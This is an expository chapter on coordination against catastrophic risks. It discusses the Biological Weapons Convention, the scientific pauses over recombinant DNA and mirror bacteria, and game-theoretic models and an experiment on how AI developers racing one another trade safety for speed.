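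"The Unilateralist's Curse" replies that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers might also have won a vote that included the public. If earlier societies discouraged independent thought too strongly, the curse may have helped by counteracting that pressure, but this would be no reason to welcome it in modern science, which rewards originality with prizes.

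The historical record covers only mistakes that humanity survived, so there is a reasonable case for tolerating mavericks in most of science but asking for wide agreement before anyone creates a self-spreading organism.

The curse also works in reverse when a single objector can block something useful. If a good proposal needs approval from all ten members of a committee, and each wrongly rejects it 5% of the time, it will fail 40% of the time. Governments trying to strengthen the main treaty against biological weapons have this problem because they make decisions by consensus.

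### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but let countries go on making them. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. They also promise to destroy any weapons they have, not to help anyone else acquire them, and to prohibit such work at home. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused or an ally may have a veto.

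The Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspectors. Much of the equipment that can grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, so an inspector often has to judge what a laboratory's staff intend.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the scale of the programme. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

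The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, without waiting for a treaty. It gave up little, because it could still deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Its restraint did not persuade the Soviet Union to follow. Ken Alibek, another senior Soviet scientist, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If his account is accurate, the Soviet programme resulted partly from suspicion, as in a trust game, and American restraint couldn't remove that suspicion because nobody could verify the restraint. Other Soviet officials may simply have wanted an advantage.

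In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol that would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and accept visits and investigations. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of American biodefence research.

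Even weak inspection can be useful against a large programme that lasts for years, though the American objection had some force. The Soviet Union broke the convention for about 17 years. If inspectors had had a 10% chance of exposing the programme each year, they would have had an 83% chance over the whole period. They would be much less likely to catch a small laboratory that needed only a few months.

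Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group's mandate, repeated in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), requires it to adopt its final report by consensus. If 180 countries each independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the group would fail to reach consensus 84% of the time. In practice small delegations rarely hold out alone, but countries may also object out of self-interest, and those objections are harder to overcome than honest disagreement.

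By the end of August 2026, negotiators in the BWC Working Group had settled 93.5% of the text at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie. They still disagreed about economic sanctions and about how far new bodies should operate by consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States questioned wording about legally binding verification. On the first day of the August session, several delegations refused to confirm passages that they had accepted in private. No agreed passage is binding unless the group adopts the whole report.

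The last session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention Tenth Session*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the whole process could implode. Even an agreement wouldn't bring inspections soon. CBW Events reports a consensus that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up another group to discuss compliance and verification.

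CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. The convention did make them disreputable, but many governments may also have had little use for weapons that are hard to control and could infect their own people. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is very reassuring about the risk of extinction, which depends more on the most dangerous programme than on how many countries have none. The Soviet Union built its huge programme while nearly all the other members were apparently complying.

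### From Asilomar to mirror bacteria

Scientists have more than once stopped potentially dangerous research without waiting for a treaty. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that the altered bacteria might spread cancer or new diseases. In July 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone the most worrying of these recombinant DNA experiments. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues cite the episode as an example of scientists creating a way to decide together instead of acting alone.

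In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared diseases failed to appear. The pause gave scientists time to agree on precautions and delayed some experiments by about seven months, but it is not known to have prevented a disaster.

A more recent pause concerns mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many biological molecules can come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth makes its proteins almost entirely from left-handed building blocks and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. The immune system often recognises molecules by their shape, so it might not detect such a bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit the growth of ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it.

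On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including 16 members of national academies and two Nobel laureates, called for a halt to efforts to create mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report supporting their case, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, but could not rule out that it would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* reports that they recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. The biochemist Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules in China, supported caution but doubted that anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future.

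The danger of mirror life is still a prediction based on what biologists know about ordinary life. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by organisers of a September 2026 conference on the subject in Singapore, concedes that some of the gravest predictions cannot be confirmed without making the organism. This uncertainty also lets honest scientists disagree about the risk, which makes mirror life a clear case where the unilateralist's curse could arise.

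Some of the scientists who signed the warning had been trying to make mirror life. Kate Adamala, the warning's lead author, was one of four principal investigators on a large US government grant for mirror-cell research. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the signatories do not believe anyone is now trying to create a mirror bacterium. Nobody can be sure of that, but funders and official bodies have made open attempts harder.

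The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have said they won't fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. The US National Academies held a workshop on the science and its risks, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary worldwide moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board recommended putting international safeguards in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

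The United States has gone furthest of the governments mentioned here. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It also requires institutions that receive federal life-sciences money to report dangerous research paid for by others. If a federally funded project unexpectedly becomes banned research, researchers and institutions that fail to recognise and report it can lose their funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. But the policy states that stopping privately funded American work will take new legislation. There is also no worldwide ban, and the policy cannot bind foreign laboratories that don't use American money.

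### Why scientists were able to stop

The Mint opinion column *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the mirror-life pause to five conditions. The scientists agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain, they were few enough to coordinate, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. Companies had not invested in creating the organism, and no government had staked its position on creating it first. The column suggests that the pause might have failed if any one of these conditions had been missing. That is hard to establish from a single success, and the Asilomar pause held without the first condition, since its organisers expected to find ways to contain the danger.

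The risk is lower when fewer groups can take a harmful step. If five groups can each take it and each has a 1% chance of misjudging it, the chance that at least one does is about 5%. With 500 groups, it is about 99%. A few specialists can also meet, read one another's evidence and notice if a colleague starts ordering unusual equipment. Berg and Adamala could speak for much of their fields, partly because they were giving up work of their own.

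The scientists also gave up little money, because the pause was short and they expected to resume the work. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA technique in November 1974, during the pause, so its commercial value was already visible. Restraint became harder once scientists were racing for a product. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to clone the insulin gene, used DNA material that the National Institutes of Health had not yet certified.

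Mirror bacteria offer even less prospect of profit than recombinant DNA did. Their main proposed use is to manufacture mirror-image molecules, which chemists can make in other ways. In the two-country race described earlier, each side was willing to risk disaster for a prize of 10. If the prize were 0, a government that believed the warning would hold back regardless of what its rival did. It wouldn't need a treaty, because making a second mirror bacterium would only add to the danger.

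In the RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States commit to never making mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying. In a prisoner's dilemma, such a promise would mean giving up a significant advantage, but here the United States would give up almost nothing. They worry more about people who reject the warning, think they can control the risk, or imagine that the organism would make a usable weapon. They therefore advise the United States to work openly with China and to avoid statements that might start a competition. A government that suspects its rival sees a military use for mirror life may start looking for one itself.

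Scientists find it much harder to agree on where to stop before the final step. Mirror-image molecules can make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and The Straits Times reports that more than 20 approved drugs already contain at least one right-handed amino acid. A ban on every mirror-image component would lose much of this benefit, while a ban on only finished organisms could let a laboratory get within one step of making one. Some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the machinery that would make a mirror cell's proteins, according to the WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Researchers and companies would have to give up more to respect an earlier line.

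The pause has held for less than two years, and most of its supporters thought a mirror cell was at least ten years away. It has not yet been tested by a laboratory that could finish one in a few months. Meanwhile the parts are getting easier to make. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a synthetic cell from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, but similar skills could help someone make one.

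If the number of capable laboratories grows from a handful to hundreds, persuading the pioneers will no longer be enough. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, then considering regulation of the key technologies. The Singapore organisers want companies that make DNA and RNA to screen their orders. Screening needs suppliers to cooperate as well as scientists, so it could stop someone who had never heard of the pause or didn't believe in it, but it works only if every important supplier takes part. If amateurs could one day make such organisms without special supplies, the remaining options would be much more intrusive, including the worldwide preventive policing that Bostrom has considered.

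## A model of rivals who gain speed by cutting safety

Scientists could give up mirror bacteria partly because finishing first would have brought them little. Developers of advanced AI, however, expect the first success to be enormously valuable, and careful testing takes time that a less careful rival can use to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this trade-off in a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. The model also fits any other race in which the winner gains most and may cause a disaster for everyone.

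The physicists who built the atomic bomb faced the same trade-off. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. His colleagues' calculations made this look very unlikely, but *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports that some worry remained until after the first test, in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had pushed the project forward, but Germany surrendered two months before the test, so rivalry can't fully explain why the test went ahead.

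In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team races and chooses how careful to be, whereas each country in the earlier two-country race chose only whether to race.

### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk, because their projects never finish.

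µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting safety. If µ is 10, a team that drops every precaution raises its score by only a tenth of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can overtake the strongest by cutting its safety by a little over 0.5.

A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

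Suppose a team with a capability of 1.5 takes full precautions and scores 0.5. A rival with a capability of 1 can beat it by choosing a safety level just under 0.5, which raises the risk of disaster to just over 50%. How often teams cut safety like this depends on what they know about one another.

### Three states of knowledge

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n.

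If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it on average, while a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es and the expected gain is εes/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster if the team was going to win anyway, which comes to ε/n. In a Nash equilibrium the gain and the cost balance:

es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, safety is 1 and there is no risk. With five teams, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%.

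In the second case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Take two teams, and suppose that both set their safety at some fixed fraction k of their capability. A rival's score is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and (1 − k)µ, so a cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/((1 − k)µ). Winning instead of losing narrowly is worth ekx, because a rival that only just loses has almost the same capability and safety. The team was already going to win with probability x/µ, so the cut costs it εx/µ. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives ek = 1 − k, or k = 1/(1 + e). For n teams, the same reasoning gives:

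s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team wins, and if µ = 2 its capability is 4/3 on average. Its average safety is therefore 2/3, which leaves a 33% risk of disaster.

In the last case, everyone knows everyone's capability, and the race is between the top two. Suppose the leader is ahead in capability by Δ and chooses safety s. The runner-up can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and its payoff is then roughly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as Δ is at least es, so the leader can choose a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1, without being overtaken.

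With e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. When µ = 2, two teams are less than 1 apart three-quarters of the time. The risk averages 56% in those races and is zero in the others, so the overall risk is 42%.

The table gives the risk of disaster when µ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
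| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In all these races the most capable team wins, just as it would have if everyone had taken full precautions, so the cuts in safety only add danger. This is a race to the bottom, in which rivals lower their safety standards in response to one another until all are worse off. With two teams and e = 1, each team's average payoff would be 0.5 if both were fully safe. It falls to 0.33 when the teams know their own capabilities and to 0.29 when they know each other's.

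### Why knowledge can raise the risk

A team suffers from its own low safety only if it wins. When neither of two teams knows its capability, each has an even chance of winning, so cutting safety is a serious risk. A team that learns it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it risks little by cutting safety. Strong teams don't offset this by being more careful. In the two-team example with e = 1, both teams were already fully safe when they knew nothing about capabilities. Once each team knows its own capability, only a team at the very top of the range is still fully safe.

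When capabilities are public, strong teams take risks too if a rival is close behind. This raises the risk considerably when skill matters a lot. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk is 1.3% if teams know only their own capabilities and 9.7% if they know both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if that capability is below 2, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are below 2, which happens 4% of the time. When teams know both capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever the two are within 1 of each other, which happens 19% of the time.

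More information sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams, e = 0.5 and µ = 1, publishing both teams' capabilities reduces it from 56% to 42%, because a modest lead is enough to make a less hostile rival give up.

Adding teams raises the risk when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and when they know everyone's. It can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With e = 1 and µ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five. Each of the five takes risks if its capability is below 5, whereas with two teams the threshold is 2. But all five fall below 5 only 3% of the time, and the best of them then runs a 17% risk on average, compared with 33% for the better of two teams that are both below 2.

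Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend splitting teams up on this basis. Splitting them would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could forget what they knew about each other's abilities. They prefer mergers, shared discoveries and anything else that reduces enmity. They also suggest steering research towards methods that give little reward for skipping precautions, which amounts to raising µ.

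### Adding luck

In this model, the competitor with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption for a race between two states, which changes the advice about secrecy. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.5, the chance of winning is 62% if m = 1 and 99% if m = 10. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

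Risk is usually higher in more decisive races, because a small cut in safety is more likely to settle the outcome. States that don't know even their own capability are still at least as safe as states that do. But publishing both sides' capabilities is now riskier than keeping them private only when the race is decisive enough. In the main example, with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, the order switches at about m = 6. As luck becomes more important, evenly matched rivals who can see each other soon gain little from cutting corners. Weak states that can't see their rivals adjust much more slowly.

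Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is safer early in a race, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and that secrecy is safer near the end. They point out that estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons in 1939–40, when physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and they put speed first.

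The other example is the imagined "missile gap". In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the Americans built theirs quickly. By 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible openness might have prevented some of this buildup. But the model is about rivals who cut safety to gain speed, and the Americans responded mainly by building more missiles, not by making each one less safe. A few chosen cases also can't test the model.

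Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the risk goes up if both states run dangerous tests during the race. Each state's precautions then partly protect its rival's victory instead of its own, so each takes fewer of them. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that if one state minds a disaster less than the other, the more careful state cuts its own safety.

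### Waiting for a safer version

Real developers can change their level of safety over time. A laboratory that comes to believe its next system could kill people may stop and spend more on precautions. Safety research can also make the same system less dangerous a year later. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states whose knowledge grows by chance over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology safely.

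In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, the danger is greatest when rivals are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which gives rivals the option to wait, finds that this is still true if they are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable, because the laggard then holds off unless it catches up. But a hostile laggard that is capable enough to have a chance will gamble while it is still behind, and the risk then falls if it catches up.

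Making a technology safer can also backfire. In one example, e is 0.3 and one state is ahead. Both states wait if the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20% each time a state uses it, and both deploy it immediately if that risk is below about 17%. Safety research that reduces the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Further improvements help, and they start helping sooner between bitter rivals, who would have used a more dangerous version anyway. The example suggests that modest progress could tempt rivals to deploy something they had been afraid to use, but it is not an argument against safety research.

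Higher enmity never makes the race safer in any of these three models. But all three assume that losing is at worst as bad as a disaster. A government might consider losing worse if it expected a rival's victory to destroy it, or if it thought the disaster would be survivable. The first formula still works when e is above 1. With two teams that know nobody's capability and µ = 2, doubling e from 1 to 2 halves each team's safety and raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 50%. The most reassuring result therefore depends on the assumption that losing is no worse than a disaster.

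### Rules, prices and the number of firms

Nobody in these races can punish a reckless team. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a regulator who could enforce full safety would remove all the risk without changing who wins. In *To regulate or not* (2019), Han, Pereira and colleagues ask when such a regulator is needed. They simulate 100 developers who race in pairs and, instead of calculating an equilibrium, tend to copy whoever is doing better.

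Each race has many rounds and a large prize at the end. A developer that ignores safety moves v times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings. When the prize is close, it outweighs almost everything else. Two careless developers share it v times sooner than two careful ones, and each keeps its share with probability 1 − p. Both are therefore better off being careful if v(1 − p) < 1, which is the same as p > 1 − 1/v.

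A careless developer also wins the whole prize against a careful one, instead of half. If developers meet careless and careful rivals equally often, a careless one earns 3v(1 − p) times as much as a careful one. Carefulness therefore spreads by imitation only if p > 1 − 1/(3v). The results for v = 1.5 are as follows.

| Chance of a setback | What is best for developers as a group | What spreads by imitation |
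| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 33% | Ignoring safety | Ignoring safety |
| 33–78% | Being careful | Ignoring safety |
| Above 78% | Being careful | Being careful |

Regulation helps only in the middle row. With more developers in each race, that row expands until the bottom one disappears, because it becomes more likely that at least one developer will ignore safety and win. The unilateralist's curse works similarly. If the prize is far off, ordinary income matters more, careful developers do well, and strict monitoring can hold back useful innovation.

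Han and colleagues call the top row the "innovation zone", but that label makes little sense for existential risk. In the model, developers who suffer a setback lose only their winnings. By that standard, getting the technology a third sooner justifies a 30% chance of disaster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) applies the same limits to developers up to five times as fast as a careful one. Under those limits, at five times the speed, everyone should ignore safety unless the chance of disaster is above 80%. The model shows how recklessness can spread by imitation even when it harms the reckless developers, but its thresholds shouldn't guide policy on a danger that could kill people outside the race.

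Rivals may also be able to restrain one another without a regulator. Stafford and Trager (2022) find in *The IAEA Solution* that a self-enforcing agreement is sometimes possible, in which the state that is behind promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty offers countries without the bomb a similar exchange.

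Governments could instead change what it costs to compete. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competitors who buy computing power. When the competitors are alike, raising the price of computing power improves safety only if performance scales faster than safety does. A large enough subsidy to one competitor can make the risk arbitrarily small. Subsidies to a competitor that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually reduce the risk, but subsidies to one that is only slightly more safety-conscious often increase it.

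In the earlier models, more competitors usually meant more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for firms with limited resources. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In the paper's model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If the same total is spread over more firms, the industry puts more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives.

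Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. The two countries that each expected −8 from racing were in the same position, since neither could stop the race by leaving it. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can help, but only in some circumstances.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

All these results depend on assumptions about how competitors behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested what people actually do, using 471 participants recruited online, 338 of whom are included in the main regressions. Players formed pairs, and each ran an imaginary company in a technology race. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted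 at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

Each player earned 1 token in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. A winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. For example, a player in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance.

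The table shows a player's average earnings in tokens if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both Unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At 10% there is no dilemma, because both players do slightly better if both are always Unsafe. At 60% and 90%, two such players would be in a trust game. Before the experiment, the researchers registered predictions that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and their choices among the gambles didn't predict what they did in the race.

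The rules may explain part of the first failure. A player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who always chose Safe, would win the race and run only a 10% risk of a setback even in the 90% group. The player's expected payoff would be about 99 tokens, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe. In the 60% group it would be about 103, so raising the maximum risk barely reduced the expected payoff from an occasional Unsafe choice.

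The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. Its players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in the main regressions, which control for players' backgrounds and attitudes to risk. The 10% group also played later and included a much larger share of South Africans.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, so these findings are suggestive at best. The clearest was that players responded to their rivals. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. But some pairs may have been more reckless from the start. In a model that allows for this, the rival's effect was less than half as large as in the corresponding main regression, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

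The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant only when the regression included players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Players who started with Unsafe tended to choose it more often later, though personality may partly explain this.

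Each setback affected only the player who suffered it, so a reckless winner could lose everything without the other player losing a token. A player who was behind risked nothing by gambling unless the gamble worked. In a race that could kill everyone, players who were behind would be risking their own lives too, which might make them more careful. But they would also be in danger however careful they were, which might make care seem pointless. We can't tell from the experiment which effect would be stronger.

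## Models in which one disaster ends the race for everyone

Three recent papers model races in which a disaster caused by one racer ruins them all, and their conclusions differ on whether greater danger slows the racers down. All three are preprints, and none tests its model against what real companies have done.

Two of the papers measure danger by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. For example, a hazard rate of 1% a month means about an 11% chance of disaster over a year.

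### Two firms and a rising safety limit

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Safety research can handle AI up to a capability limit that rises at a steady speed g, below 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the limit. While either is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. The risk at any moment depends only on how far the more capable firm is above the limit. A pause doesn't remove the danger at once, because the systems already built stay dangerous until safety research catches up.

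Pacing means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of a technology's capability so that safety work can keep up. In this model, two equally advanced firms pace by both moving along the limit at speed g, and no disaster ever happens. If they race forever, a disaster is certain to happen eventually.

A firm's profit grows at α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed, where α is larger than β. A firm's speed is 1 if it races and g if it paces. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, profit grows at a rate of 1 when both firms race, 0.5 when both pace, and 0 for a firm that paces while its rival races. Compared with both racing, pacing together therefore lowers a firm's profit growth by 0.5, and pacing alone lowers it by 1. In general, these reductions are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α.

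The firms weigh these costs against the danger of racing. Since the hazard can rise as they race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety limit worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing hazard. The two costs of slowing down, 0.5 and 1, are also the cutoffs that separate three kinds of race. The table gives each firm's discounted profits, per unit of its current profit, when the firms start level at the limit and discount the future at a rate of 3.

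| Effective hazard | Both race forever | Both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

Below 0.5, both firms prefer racing, even though it ends in certain disaster, because they value the profits they make before the disaster more than the profits they lose afterward. They therefore have no coordination failure to solve, and binding agreements between them wouldn't help. Everyone else needs protection, but their losses don't appear in the model. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted any of those losses.

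When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and one firm is exactly at the safety limit, 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the speed of safety research, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing and the leader joins in again, the leader's payoff is 0.3396, less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. But if the rival starts pacing once it has caught up, the leader gets about 0.370, which is more than it would have got by racing. This is a trust game, like the two-country race in which the risk is 15% if one country races and 20% if both do.

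Above 1, a leader gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never slows down, because the reduction in danger outweighs the lost lead. A firm level with a racing rival can't reduce the danger this way, because the rival will pass the limit regardless.

Pacing also has to start early. Suppose the hazard jumps to 0.9 as soon as either firm passes the limit, and remains at 0.9. Once two firms that are level with each other have raced beyond the limit for about an eighth of a unit of time, both do better by racing on than by pausing until safety catches up. If they paused at that point, they would give up growth while the danger continued.

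Faster safety research favours pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so even a constant hazard of 0.3 rules out endless racing. But if researchers instead make AI beyond the limit less dangerous, so that the hazard falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while g stays at 0.5, pacing is no longer an equilibrium. A modest safety improvement can backfire in a similar way in Stafford and colleagues' model.

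Firms that remember past behaviour can also use threats. They can pace as long as both have always done so, and race forever if either stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that this works whenever both firms prefer pacing to racing and the hazard is low enough to make the threat believable. Cooperation isn't always safe, though, because in some cases both firms earn more by taking turns to race beyond the limit than by pacing.

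### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

In the setup so far, each firm can see the other's capability immediately. But AI companies often use a new model internally before they release it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. A model earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when its developer deploys it.

A firm that secretly starts racing gains ground on a pacing rival throughout the lag. When the rival finds out, it starts racing too but can't close the gap, because both firms are now at top speed. The cheat keeps its lead, and the higher profits that come with it, until a disaster happens. The table shows the payoffs with the same numbers as before and a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the limit.

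| Lag | Cheat's lead when the rival responds | Payoff from cheating | Payoff from pacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Pacing is possible here only if the lag is no longer than about 0.61. It is impossible at any lag if the effective hazard is below 0.5, and possible at any lag if the hazard is 1 or more. Between those values, verifying work inside the companies could make pacing possible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could shorten or eliminate the lag.

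*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model that also shows how slow information can keep a race going. In this model, a firm that stops can never restart, and only new development is dangerous. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop before the danger gets too high, provided the hazard eventually outweighs the gain from going further. Once it does, either firm can stop, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the other keeps adding to the danger. Racing forever, which makes disaster certain, can then be an equilibrium.

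In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop. Suppose each firm would rather stop immediately if the other did. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop at once or race forever, and when it is high, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can sometimes do harm, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. If detection is faster still, early stopping becomes possible again.

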